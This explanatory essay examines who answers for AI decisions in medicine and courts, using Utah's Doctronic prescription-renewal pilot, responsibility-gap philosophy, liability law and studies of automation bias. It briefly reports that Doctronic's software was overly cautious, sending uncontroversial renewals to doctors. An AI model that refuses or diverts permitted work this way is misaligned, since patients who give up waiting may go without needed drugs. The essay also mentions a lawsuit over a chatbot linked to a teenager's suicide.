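Arbitration could also delay a court ruling on whether a company like Doctronic has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace that the courts hadn't worked this out, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". If patients can bring their claims only in private, the question may not reach a judge for some time.

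### One wrong renewal

Suppose a hospital finds that the woman on apixaban has a bleeding ulcer and tells her to stop taking it. She misunderstands, and two weeks later she asks Doctronic for a renewal and mentions that she has been in hospital with stomach trouble. The software should refer her to a doctor, but it renews the prescription for 90 days, and she has a serious bleed.

The patient would know whom to blame if her own doctor had made this mistake. Jaiswal and colleagues describe the usual line of responsibility as a named clinician, a licence, a board and a malpractice insurer.

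She can't sue the software over a Phase Three renewal, so Doctronic is the obvious defendant. If its log shows that she mentioned the hospital and the software renewed the prescription anyway, she has good evidence of carelessness. Her case would be weaker if she had said nothing and the ulcer was recorded only in the hospital's notes, because she would then have to argue that renewing a blood thinner without seeing those notes was careless.

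The AI office's May memorandum might help her make that argument. In it, the office proposed that Doctronic ask anyone renewing apixaban about signs of bleeding, recent procedures and interacting drugs, and refer the patient to a doctor if any answer was yes. The first renewal would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a doctor at around day 90. A lawyer could cite these precautions as evidence of what reasonable care requires, although a tribunal might decide that it requires less.

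The patient would have a weaker case against the doctor named on the prescription. The state's waiver protects the doctor's licence but doesn't rule out damages, so the patient could try to sue her. She would reply that she had never treated or heard of the patient. In Phase One the case would be much more like ordinary malpractice, because a doctor would have approved this particular renewal.

The pharmacist could have spotted a dangerous combination of drugs but had no way of knowing about the ulcer. The doctor who first prescribed apixaban was right to do so at the time and may not know about the renewal. The state approved the arrangement, but governments are generally immune from suits over licensing decisions. Doctronic may argue that the patient is partly at fault because the hospital had told her to stop taking the drug.

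A patient could win a claim against Doctronic without it appearing on any doctor's record. The federal malpractice data bank records payments made on behalf of individual practitioners, so it wouldn't include a payment made for the company alone. Another state considering whether to admit Doctronic would have to ask Utah or the company about past claims.

But her own doctor's practice might not have taken more care. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy pointed out that doctors covering for colleagues often approve refills from a queue with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can also supply a 30-day emergency refill of many drugs without asking a doctor. The office conceded that these comparisons don't fully excuse Doctronic, because missing records matter most in long-term illness. Still, a tired doctor could have renewed the apixaban in five seconds. Unlike Doctronic,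 that doctor could not have denied being the patient's doctor and would have had a medical licence at risk.

### What the first nine months showed

Doctronic's founders thought that tens of thousands of patients in Utah might use the system in its first year, Fortune reported. But patients made only 2,317 refill requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, according to Nonalgorithmic's summary of state data. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data, and the public radio station KUER published them in October 2026.

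That is at most about a quarter of the requests. But in figures the state released after five months, the AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. The two sets of figures probably count different things, since a patient who fails the identity check, for example, never gets as far as a recommendation.

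Doctronic reports 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. At launch, it claimed more than 99% agreement. That figure may come from the study it cited in its proposal to the state, in which its treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. Two of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study, and its cases were not prescription renewals.

A rate of agreement is also a limited measure of safety. A doctor who sees the software's recommendation before forming her own view may go along with it, and the 3% of cases in which doctors disagreed could be harmless or dangerous. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that Doctronic had rated the disagreements as no worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". Nobody had reported a serious safety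 incident, though an outside team that deliberately attacked the system had found potential vulnerabilities.

By the time of KUER's report, ten volunteer clinicians were reviewing the data for the state. In 13 renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns. That is about 2% if the clinicians reviewed 600 renewals, and more if they reviewed fewer. In Phase One a doctor could stop a renewal before it reached the pharmacy, so these patients were not necessarily harmed. But at a rate of 2%, two physicians would object to about 200 of every 10,000 renewals issued without that check.

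To judge that number fairly, the state would also need to know how often two doctors object to a renewal by a third. It would need to count unnecessary referrals too, because a patient who gives up while waiting for an appointment may stop taking a drug she needs. Zach Boyd, who runs the AI office, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Doctronic had so far been overly cautious and often sent uncontroversial decisions to doctors.

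### The medical board objects

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned about Doctronic only after the service was live. In a letter dated April 20, its members wrote that every refill involves checking doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without these checks may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. They asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately until it could be discussed further. The American College of Physicians joined the board's call in a letter to its chair, arguing that clinical decisions must rest on professional judgment and accountability.

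The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and reminded them that such recommendations should come out of public meetings. They mainly argued that the pilot was still in Phase One, so a doctor approved every renewal before it went out. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch, and that the board's role was advisory. They invited board members to look at the data as it came in.

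The argument about Phase One fairly answered the demand for immediate suspension, but it doesn't apply to the later phases, in which nobody approves a renewal in advance. The dispute also shows how far the pilot moved accountability away from the licensing system, which can question a doctor about a bad prescription but had agreed not to use its main powers here. Perrone reports that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the program instead. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office is supposed to foster innovation as well as protect the public.

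Still, the office took up several of the doctors' and pharmacists' concerns. Two weeks after refusing the suspension, it proposed the stricter rules for blood thinners, new limits on steroids such as prednisone, and the removal of flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, from Doctronic's list. The complaints had reached somebody who could change the software's rules, which is roughly what Boer and Sileno ask of a contestable system. Patients would have been better off if the doctors had been able to raise their concerns before the launch.

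### More pilots

Utah has since expanded its AI health care pilots. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists pilots by three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two major health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reported in October that the new projects include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and that the state has brought in outside evaluators.

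Unlike Doctronic's system, the AI in the acne pilot can issue a first prescription. But doctors must review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). This review makes it easier to say who answers for a mistake than in Phase Three of the Doctronic pilot, even though a new prescription is a bigger decision than a renewal. But it also reduces the saving in doctors' time that made automated renewals attractive.

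### Should a machine have a licence?

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah had in effect begun "giving something that is not human a medical license". He isn't against AI prescribing, but he wants it to meet standards like those for doctors, who go through years of training and tests. In 2025, he and several colleagues asked in JAMA Internal Medicine whether it was time to license clinical AI. Bressman also criticised the pilot in a 2026 Health Affairs Forefront article, *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah: A Flawed Regulatory Playbook*.

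Doctronic's agreement already resembles a licence in some ways. It allows a narrow range of work and starts with a period under supervision, much as a hospital supervises a newly qualified doctor. But the company did not have to pass an independent examination, and the regulator that normally issues medical licences mostly promised not to intervene.

A licence might give Doctronic more protection than its current agreement does. A medical board generally needs a reason to revoke a doctor's licence and has to give her a hearing, whereas Utah's AI office can end Doctronic's agreement without giving a reason. A company with a full licence would probably expect a hearing too, and could keep operating while it contested the revocation, unless the regulator had emergency powers.

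Suspending the licence would stop the software everywhere in the state at once. That would protect patients from a fault more thoroughly than suspending one doctor does, since the doctor's colleagues may have the same bad habits and would still be practising. But every patient who relied on the service would need another way to renew prescriptions, possibly in a county with hardly any doctors. The regulator would need a plan for these patients before suspending the licence, such as a short automatic extension for low-risk drugs.

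Suspension would currently cost Doctronic very little in lost fees. At $4 each, 600 renewals bring in $2,400, less than many doctors lose in a week off work. Suspension would be a greater threat to the company's plans to expand into other states, but only if regulators there found out about it. A licence for software would therefore need a register like the one Leibo and colleagues propose.

To the woman who bled, the conditions of a licence might matter more than the power to suspend it. A regulator could refuse to license any service that makes patients sign away malpractice claims, withholds their records, or has no doctor who will discuss a decision with them. It could also require enough insurance to pay for a serious injury. Suspending Doctronic would protect other patients, but she would still need her records to find out what went wrong and the insurance to pay her hospital bill.

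## Making the people behind the machine answer

Utah made the company Doctronic responsible for what its software did. If this works, a machine could decide cases in a clinic or court without being accountable itself, as long as a person or company answered for it.

Some philosophers doubt that it would be fair to blame anybody for what a learning machine does. A practical worry is that the blame will fall on an employee who signed off on the machine's output but had little chance of catching the mistake.

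### The responsibility gap

The philosophical problem got its name from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias starts with the usual view that the operator is responsible for the consequences if a machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle exploded, the manufacturer is to blame.

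This division is fair because it matches who has control. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) adds that people are not excused if they lost control through recklessness or were ignorant through negligence.

Matthias argues that nobody meets the conditions when a machine learns. For example, an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building might strand an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. A machine that learns by trial and error is also bound to make some errors. In Matthias's view, knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't help, because nobody can tell from that figure which lift will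 fail or when.

Matthias's medical example is software that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, in places with no senior pathologist. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. A healthy patient who is told she has cancer may suffer badly, but Matthias thinks the programmer did the best he could. He rejects the idea of having a human expert check every diagnosis, because with an expert available "nobody would need the machine in the first place".

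The cancer example is weaker than the lift example. The programmer knew there would be false alarms and chose to have more of them, so he foresaw the kind of harm, though not which patient would suffer it. Surgeons likewise know that some patients will get infections, but not which ones. Also, most AI devices that American regulators have cleared don't keep learning after a hospital installs them, so the hospital can test the version its patients will encounter.

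### Is anything missing?

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks when such gaps would occur, without ruling them out. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks. It injures bystanders in a way she couldn't have predicted, but she is plainly to blame. So is anyone who knowingly takes an unreasonable risk or wants to cause harm. A gap can therefore arise only when everyone took due care. Königs challenges believers in the gap to name conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but becomes blameless because the machine is autonomous.

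That is hard in the clinic's case. Suppose the clinic tested its prescribing model on thousands of past cases and monitored it closely, but the model still failed on a combination of drugs that nobody had thought of. Nobody would deserve blame for that, just as nobody would if a scanner broke because of a metal flaw that every inspection had missed. Medicine has always had harms that were nobody's fault, such as an allergic reaction to penicillin in a patient whose allergy nobody knew about.

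Daniel Tigard goes further and denies that there is a gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), he argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new technologies. He draws on Shoemaker's distinction between kinds of responsibility to argue that when one kind doesn't apply, another still may. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (2023) replies to several attempts to explain away the gap in medicine. Some appeal to the clinical standard of care, which assumes that a doctor who meets it has done nothing morally wrong by relying on a system she can't understand. Others trace the harm to a person who helped cause it, but causing a harm isn't enough to make someone morally responsible for it.

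In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A doctor with one intensive care bed and two dying patients will do something terrible whichever she chooses, and letting a machine choose might spare her some of the burden. But the family of the patient who didn't get the bed would still want a person to talk to them about the decision, even if nobody had done anything wrong.

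### Answering without being at fault

Maximilian Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) gives an account of why the family would be entitled to that conversation. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but it would be callous of him to call the death bad luck and say it had nothing to do with him. Kiener holds that the driver owes the parents an answer, in which he should acknowledge his part, explain his precautions and perhaps apologise.

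Kiener argues that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. Giubilini (2025) applies this to doctors in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*. Doctors have a duty to guard against harming patients, and using software doesn't remove it. Giubilini repeats Kiener's contrasting example of someone who opens a door and breaks a vase behind it. That person owes no explanation because they had no duty to guard against such an accident.

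On this account, AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. In Kiener's example, a self-driving vehicle is involved in a fatal crash. Software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and the user may all have contributed, and each had some duty to guard against accidents. The difficulty is then dealing with so many answerable people, which is close to what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. If a patient rings the clinic, the supplier and the supplier's testing contractor, and each tells her to ask one of the others, she is no better off than if there were a gap.

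Someone could volunteer to answer for the harm. In a later book, Kiener (2025) argues that taking responsibility may be a "normative power", meaning that people can give themselves a duty by declaring it, as they do when they promise. The clinic's medical director could tell the man who went through withdrawal that she will answer for what the software did. She would then owe him an explanation, an apology and some effort to prevent a repeat, and he could hold her to these duties or release her from them. She could take responsibility before or after the harm. But she must have been involved in building or using the system, because an offer from a stranger would mean little to him and might even be insulting.

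A doctor can't volunteer for blame in the same way. In 2015 the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that military commanders should accept blame in advance for whatever their autonomous weapons do. Kiener objects that a commander who did something wrong is to blame without any agreement, and that blaming one who did nothing wrong is a mistake whatever she agreed to. This seems right. A hospital that has a doctor sign for a machine can therefore oblige her to explain its errors, but it can't make her guilty of errors she had no way of noticing.

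People may not come forward. A director who expects a lawsuit has good reason to say nothing. Most American states keep a doctor's expressions of sympathy out of evidence, but fewer protect an admission of fault. Kiener suggests making answerability a condition of certain posts, and a clinic could easily write it into the medical director's contract. The man would then be sure of an explanation, though he would still have to get compensation from somewhere else.

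### Suing the doctor, the hospital or the maker

A patient's most familiar claim is for negligence against the doctor. The court compares what the doctor did with what a competent colleague would have done given the same recommendation. If the software suggests ten times the normal dose and she prescribes it, the software's recommendation doesn't excuse her. She has a much stronger defence if nothing available to her showed that the recommendation was wrong.

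In the United States, a jury usually decides this after hearing experts hired by each side. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that German courts appoint independent experts, whose opinion is often decisive. Claims have tended to go no further than the doctor. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2020) noted that British and Irish courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers liable for healthcare software.

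A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of doctors it employs. In the United States, though, many hospital doctors are independent contractors, so the patient may have to show that the hospital itself was careless. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that hospitals have their own duties to maintain safe equipment, choose competent doctors, supervise the care on their premises and adopt adequate rules. A hospital could breach these duties by buying software without testing it on its own patients. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used sepsis alarm on the university's own patients and found that it missed two thirds of those who developed sepsis.

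Suing the hospital also fits Matthias's point about control better than suing the doctor does. Managers choose the software, decide how many cases each doctor reviews in a day, and can switch the system off. A doctor in the middle of a shift usually can't do any of this.

The maker may face a claim for a defective product. In the United States, such claims have been difficult to bring over software, which courts have often treated as a service or as information. A maker of medical products can also usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is supposed to tell the patient what matters. That rule makes little sense when no doctor sees the case. But courts are becoming more open to product liability claims over software. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such claims proceed against Character Technologies, the maker of a chatbot app, over the suicide of a fourteen-year-old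 boy.

People harmed by a court's software have much less chance of holding anyone liable than patients injured by a diagnostic program, who may be able to sue three defendants. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued the foundation behind the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that New Jersey judges use when deciding whom to release before trial. She alleged that a man whom a court had released days earlier had murdered her son. A federal appeals court rejected her claim, holding that the score wasn't a product under New Jersey law. Judicial immunity would also have prevented her from suing the judge.

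### Europe's new product rules

The European Union is replacing its 1985 product liability rules with Directive 2024/2853. The new directive expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, but exempts free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless.

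Proving a defect in a neural network could be prohibitively expensive, so the directive makes it easier. Once the claimant has a plausible case, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court must presume the product was defective. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows they are likely. The maker can try to rebut these presumptions.

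The directive also deals with Matthias's lift. When courts judge whether a product was defective, they must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after it is sold. Normally a maker can escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale, but this defence fails if the defect comes from an update, or from a missing security update, that was within the maker's control. Makers can't limit their liability by contract, so a clause like Doctronic's $200 cap would not protect a company against such a claim.

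The new rules apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states have to write them into national law. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025, which left parliament about a year to pass it. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. The country's courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the patient may have a claim against the state for being late.

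The directive will help patients more than people in court. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. If faulty software led a judge to give custody to the wrong parent, the directive wouldn't cover the loss of custody alone. It doesn't cover discrimination either.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, might have filled part of that gap. It covered fault-based claims, such as a claim that a hospital or employer had used an AI system carelessly. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. People who want to sue the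 user of an AI system therefore still depend on national law, which varies by country.

### The person who signs

Most institutions would rather not leave accountability to lawsuits, so they have a person sign off on the machine's decisions. This works only if people notice when the machine is wrong, and they often don't. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion over other evidence, leads people both to follow bad suggestions and to miss problems the computer doesn't flag.

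In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested whether radiologists defer to AI by having 27 of them read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

Training may not solve it either. In a trial in Pakistan that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported in 2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers planted errors in half of the advice one group received. That group averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice contained no errors.

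Governments have written many laws on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms. In a 2022 article, Ben Green, who studies public policy and algorithms, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted fully automated decisions, while others required that officials be free to override the algorithm or that their involvement be "meaningful". Green concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He thought the policies could also do harm by making faulty algorithms look safe to use and letting agencies and vendors shift responsibility onto front-line staff.

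Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to show that using one is appropriate and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to reject the plan. A hospital could gather the evidence on oversight fairly easily by slipping known errors into its doctors' queues and counting how many they catch.

### Blaming the nearest human

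The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls the person held responsible in such systems a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator with only limited control over what happened absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators took much of the blame, but a light on their control panel had led them to think a stuck-open valve was closed.

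In a more recent case, a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg. The car's sensors detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable and charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

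Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for not guarding against the inattention that sets in when people watch a machine that nearly always works. Uber had previously cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

### What jurors do to a doctor who disagrees

If a doctor overrules the machine and turns out to be wrong, a jury may judge her more harshly than if there had been no machine. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this in 2025 with more than 1,300 American adults, as Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes. Participants acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits, one against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and the other against one who had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers varied whether an AI had also read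 the scan, what it had found and whether participants learned how often it made mistakes. These are the percentages who sided with the patient:

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Chest abnormality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, with its error rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, with its error rate | 48.8% | 73.1% |

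The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Having an AI agree with her helped her only slightly with mock jurors, but when she contradicted an AI that was right, the share who sided against her rose by about 17 percentage points in the brain bleed case and 14 in the chest case. Telling jurors how often the AI's alarms were false eliminated this increase in the brain bleed case but removed less than half of it in the chest case. Real jurors would also hear experts and argue with one another, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a courtroom.

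There is reason to expect the same bias in real trials, however. Nobody sues a radiologist for ignoring a false alarm, since the patient is fine, so juries see only the cases where she ignored a correct one. In a 2026 survey, *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 12 of 65 radiologists agreed that their brain bleed software gave an acceptably low number of false alarms, and only two trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. If most of the alarms are false, their distrust is sensible, but one of these radiologists will eventually dismiss a real bleed.

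Rejecting an AI's recommendation seems to be safer for a doctor when ordinary practice supports the rejection. Tacconelli and colleagues asked 1,202 Americans to rate, from 1 to 7, how reasonable a doctor's decision was in a case where a chemotherapy dose harmed a cancer patient. When the AI recommended the standard dose, doctors who accepted it scored 5.45 and those who rejected it 4.74. When it recommended an unusual dose, the scores were 5.16 for accepting and 5.03 for rejecting, a difference that could easily be chance. German courts rely on doctors as experts, and a sample of 248 German doctors also rated rejecting the standard recommendation as less reasonable than accepting it. A radiologist who sees no bleed has no equivalent of a standard dose to rely on, only her own reading of the scan.

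### What a signature needs

Lawyers already have a version of sign-off that works reasonably well. Under Rule 11 of the American federal court rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Peter LoDuca signed a brief that a colleague had researched with ChatGPT, and several of the cases it cited didn't exist. The judge fined both lawyers and their firm $5,000. The fine was fair to LoDuca because he could have looked up the cases in an afternoon and refused to sign.

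Many signers have far less time. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months using a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too little time to read a patient's file. Cigna said the system was a simple way to speed up payment for routine tests.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes a follow-up by Bernstein's group that suggests how hospitals might use a radiologist's time. In the study, 282 people judged the same brain bleed case. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in her duty of care when she looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. That figure was 53% when she had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result, close to the figure for no AI in the earlier study. Reading first should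 also make her less likely to defer to the AI, since she has already formed a view. If she reads sixty scans a day and the AI flags six, second looks of four minutes each would take 24 minutes. That time would rise quickly if the software gave many false alarms.

Signers also need the evidence the machine used and some idea of what it lacked. A doctor reviewing a blood thinner renewal without the hospital's notes can't find out about the ulcer, however much time she has. She should also know how often the system is wrong about similar patients, which would help her decide and might later help her in front of a jury. A judge who has heard two days of evidence in a custody case is much better placed to reject a machine's draft than one who gets only a summary.

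Some people who sign off on an algorithm's decisions are free to refuse only in theory. STAT reported in 2023 that a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted, and that staff who missed this target risked losing their jobs. UnitedHealth said the algorithm was only a guide and didn't determine coverage. An employee with a target like that has little reason to exercise judgment, and it would be unfair to hold her responsible for a patient's early discharge.

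Even a doctor with the authority to overrule the software will hesitate if doing so puts her at risk. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients then suffer anxiety and unnecessary tests. Judges can't be sued, but many have to face voters. If a judge releases a defendant whom the software rated high-risk and he kills someone, newspapers will report the score, but nobody will find out that a low-risk defendant she jailed would have behaved.

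Employers can reduce this pressure by promising to pay any damages when a doctor rejects the machine's advice in good faith and writes down her reasons. They can also keep a record of every refusal, including the ones that spared a patient a pointless scan, so that her lawyer could show a jury how often she had been right.

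## Why some hold that a human must answer

Some people think only a human should make certain decisions. They would object to letting a clinic's software decide what to prescribe, even if it made fewer mistakes than any doctor. They would still object if the clinic tested the software thoroughly, insured it and made a medical director answer for its mistakes.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, defended an early version of this view in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Ten years earlier he had published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. He was alarmed that some psychiatrists saw it as the beginning of a real treatment. One group, led by Kenneth Colby, thought a computer could handle several hundred patients an hour.

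Weizenbaum also recalled that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and had answered "nothing". Weizenbaum thought the question itself was obscene. He conceded that computers could make judicial decisions and might get some of them right, but always on a basis that no human should accept. People learn what matters to other people by having a body, growing up in a family and knowing that they will die, and a computer does not learn in any of these ways. He therefore wanted to keep computers out of any job that involves "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love".

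It is hard to tell which jobs those are. Bank tellers can treat customers with respect, but few people think it obscene to replace them with cash machines, and a company suing over a late delivery isn't seeking love from the judge. McCarthy complained in a review that such vehement and vague moralising invites abuse by people in authority. Later writers have tried to say more precisely what a machine would lack.

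### Judges who could be judged

In 2019 two American law professors, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, proposed that judging in a democracy requires "role-reversibility". Frank Pasquale quotes their principle in a review for Jotwell: "Those who exercise judgment should be vulnerable, reciprocally, to its processes and effects." A judge who sends a burglar to prison could be arrested, tried and imprisoned herself, whereas sentencing software could not. The argument runs roughly like this:

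1. In a democracy, a judgment is legitimate only if citizens can regard it as part of governing themselves.
2. They can regard it that way only if the judge and the person judged could have been in each other's places.
3. A machine could never be in the place of the person it judges.
4. So a machine's judgment is not legitimate in this sense, however accurate it is.

The second premise is the unusual one. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think a judge should be able to say that she is applying a law that we all impose on ourselves, and that today it happens to apply to someone else. The defendant should be able to say that someone like him is applying it. Juries are their best example, because jurors come from the public and return to it. Being subject to judgment themselves may also make people judge more carefully, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think it would be valuable even if it didn't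 affect accuracy. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh would accept an AI judge whose opinions were persuasive enough, but by this standard persuasiveness wouldn't be enough.

One objection is that judges rarely face the penalties they impose. Very few go to prison, and a judge who fines people for sleeping in a park almost certainly has a home. The principle can't require that a judge be likely to suffer the same penalty, so it presumably requires only that the same law apply to her. Some judges don't meet even this requirement. American immigration judges must be citizens, and the government can't deport citizens, so none of them could receive the deportation orders they issue unless they first lost their citizenship. Few people think this makes the orders illegitimate.

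A defender could answer that an immigration judge can at least imagine being forced to leave her home. That seems true, but it replaces the requirement that judges be subject to the law with a requirement that they understand what it does to people. Some judges put the worry this way. Neilson (2026), in *The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night*, reports that Peter Quinlan, the Chief Justice of Western Australia, thinks the lack of conscious experience could make law "inhuman". The argument would then depend on whether machines have experiences and whether a decision-maker needs them, and would no longer be about democracy.

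Another objection is that citizens can impose a machine on themselves. Suppose a legislature lets software set the fines for late tax returns. The legislators who voted for it can be fined like anyone else, even though the software can't be. Speed cameras already work a little like this. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could fairly reply that a camera only measures speed and a rule sets the fine, whereas someone choosing between probation and three years in prison has to weigh competing considerations. Their argument is therefore most convincing where the law leaves a lot of discretion.

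Companies and other organisations also have power over people without being subject to it themselves. In England, a local council can acquire parental responsibility for a child through a care order, but the council itself can never be subject to such an order, either as a child or as a parent. The social workers who make its decisions could lose their own children under the same law, however, so the example is a weak objection to role-reversibility. It would be a stronger one if the council let software decide and kept the social workers only to sign the forms.

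None of this applies to medicine. Nobody thinks that an obstetrician has to be capable of pregnancy.

### Mercy

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier. They argue that a humane legal system needs mercy and that nobody could automate it, even in principle. They connect the idea with ancient philosophers, including Aristotle and Seneca. Aristotle thought judges should correct a general law when its wording produces a result the lawmaker wouldn't have wanted. Seneca described mercy as leniency by someone with the power to punish more harshly.

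Suppose a woman steals from her employer to pay for her son's medical treatment, and the judge gives her six months in prison instead of the usual twelve. Sentencing software could also give her six months. But if it does so because a rule shortens sentences for parents of sick children, she is entitled to the reduction. Mercy usually means treating someone more leniently than they are entitled to, so a reduction required by a rule is no longer mercy.

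This is a good reason to doubt that a program with fixed rules could be merciful. It is less convincing about a language model, which could be told to reduce a sentence whenever leniency seems right, without a list of qualifying reasons. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez would presumably say that nothing had moved the model to be lenient. The woman might not mind, since she would still be home six months sooner.

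Mercy can also exist without role-reversibility. Seneca addressed his essay on mercy to the emperor Nero, whom no court could try. He reminded Nero that everybody has done wrong, which is close to what Henderson and Brennan-Marquez have in mind, but he evidently thought that a man above the law could be merciful.

Someone other than the judge can show mercy. Many American criminal laws set minimum sentences that a judge cannot lower out of mercy, but a governor or president can shorten a sentence afterwards. A state could let software set sentences and leave mercy to a pardon board, although the board would need far more staff than such boards have now. In disputes between private people, mercy is often inappropriate. A judge who excuses a tenant's rent does so at the landlord's expense, and a judge in a custody case is supposed to consider the child's interests rather than show mercy to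 a parent.

### The judge's standing

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, Tamez and Symons consider what AI would do to judges. They set aside the dignity that every human being has, because they think technology can't reduce it. A judge also has a social dignity that comes with her office and that she can lose. If someone who doesn't know she is a judge spits at her feet, he insults her as a person but doesn't harm her standing as a judge. She can damage that standing herself by taking bribes or not knowing the law.

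Tamez and Symons think that judges earn much of their standing by reasoning in public. If software interprets the law for them, they may become overseers of its output, and their own legal reasoning may get worse without practice. Software could also steer them towards one legal philosophy. American judges, for example, still rely heavily on the federal sentencing guidelines, although the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005.

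But Tamez and Symons also accept that it can be good for a role to lose some of its dignity. If software could give tenants a fair decision in a week instead of a year, protecting the standing of judges would be a poor reason to make them wait. That standing matters to other people mainly because it helps them accept rulings they dislike. Researchers could test this by comparing how often people obey orders from machines and from judges. The experiments by Chen and colleagues measured how fair a procedure seemed to people who had read about it, not whether people obeyed the resulting orders. Tamez and Symons don't call for a ban. They want software that judges can understand, training in how to use it, and judges who continue to give their own reasons.

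### Control without authority

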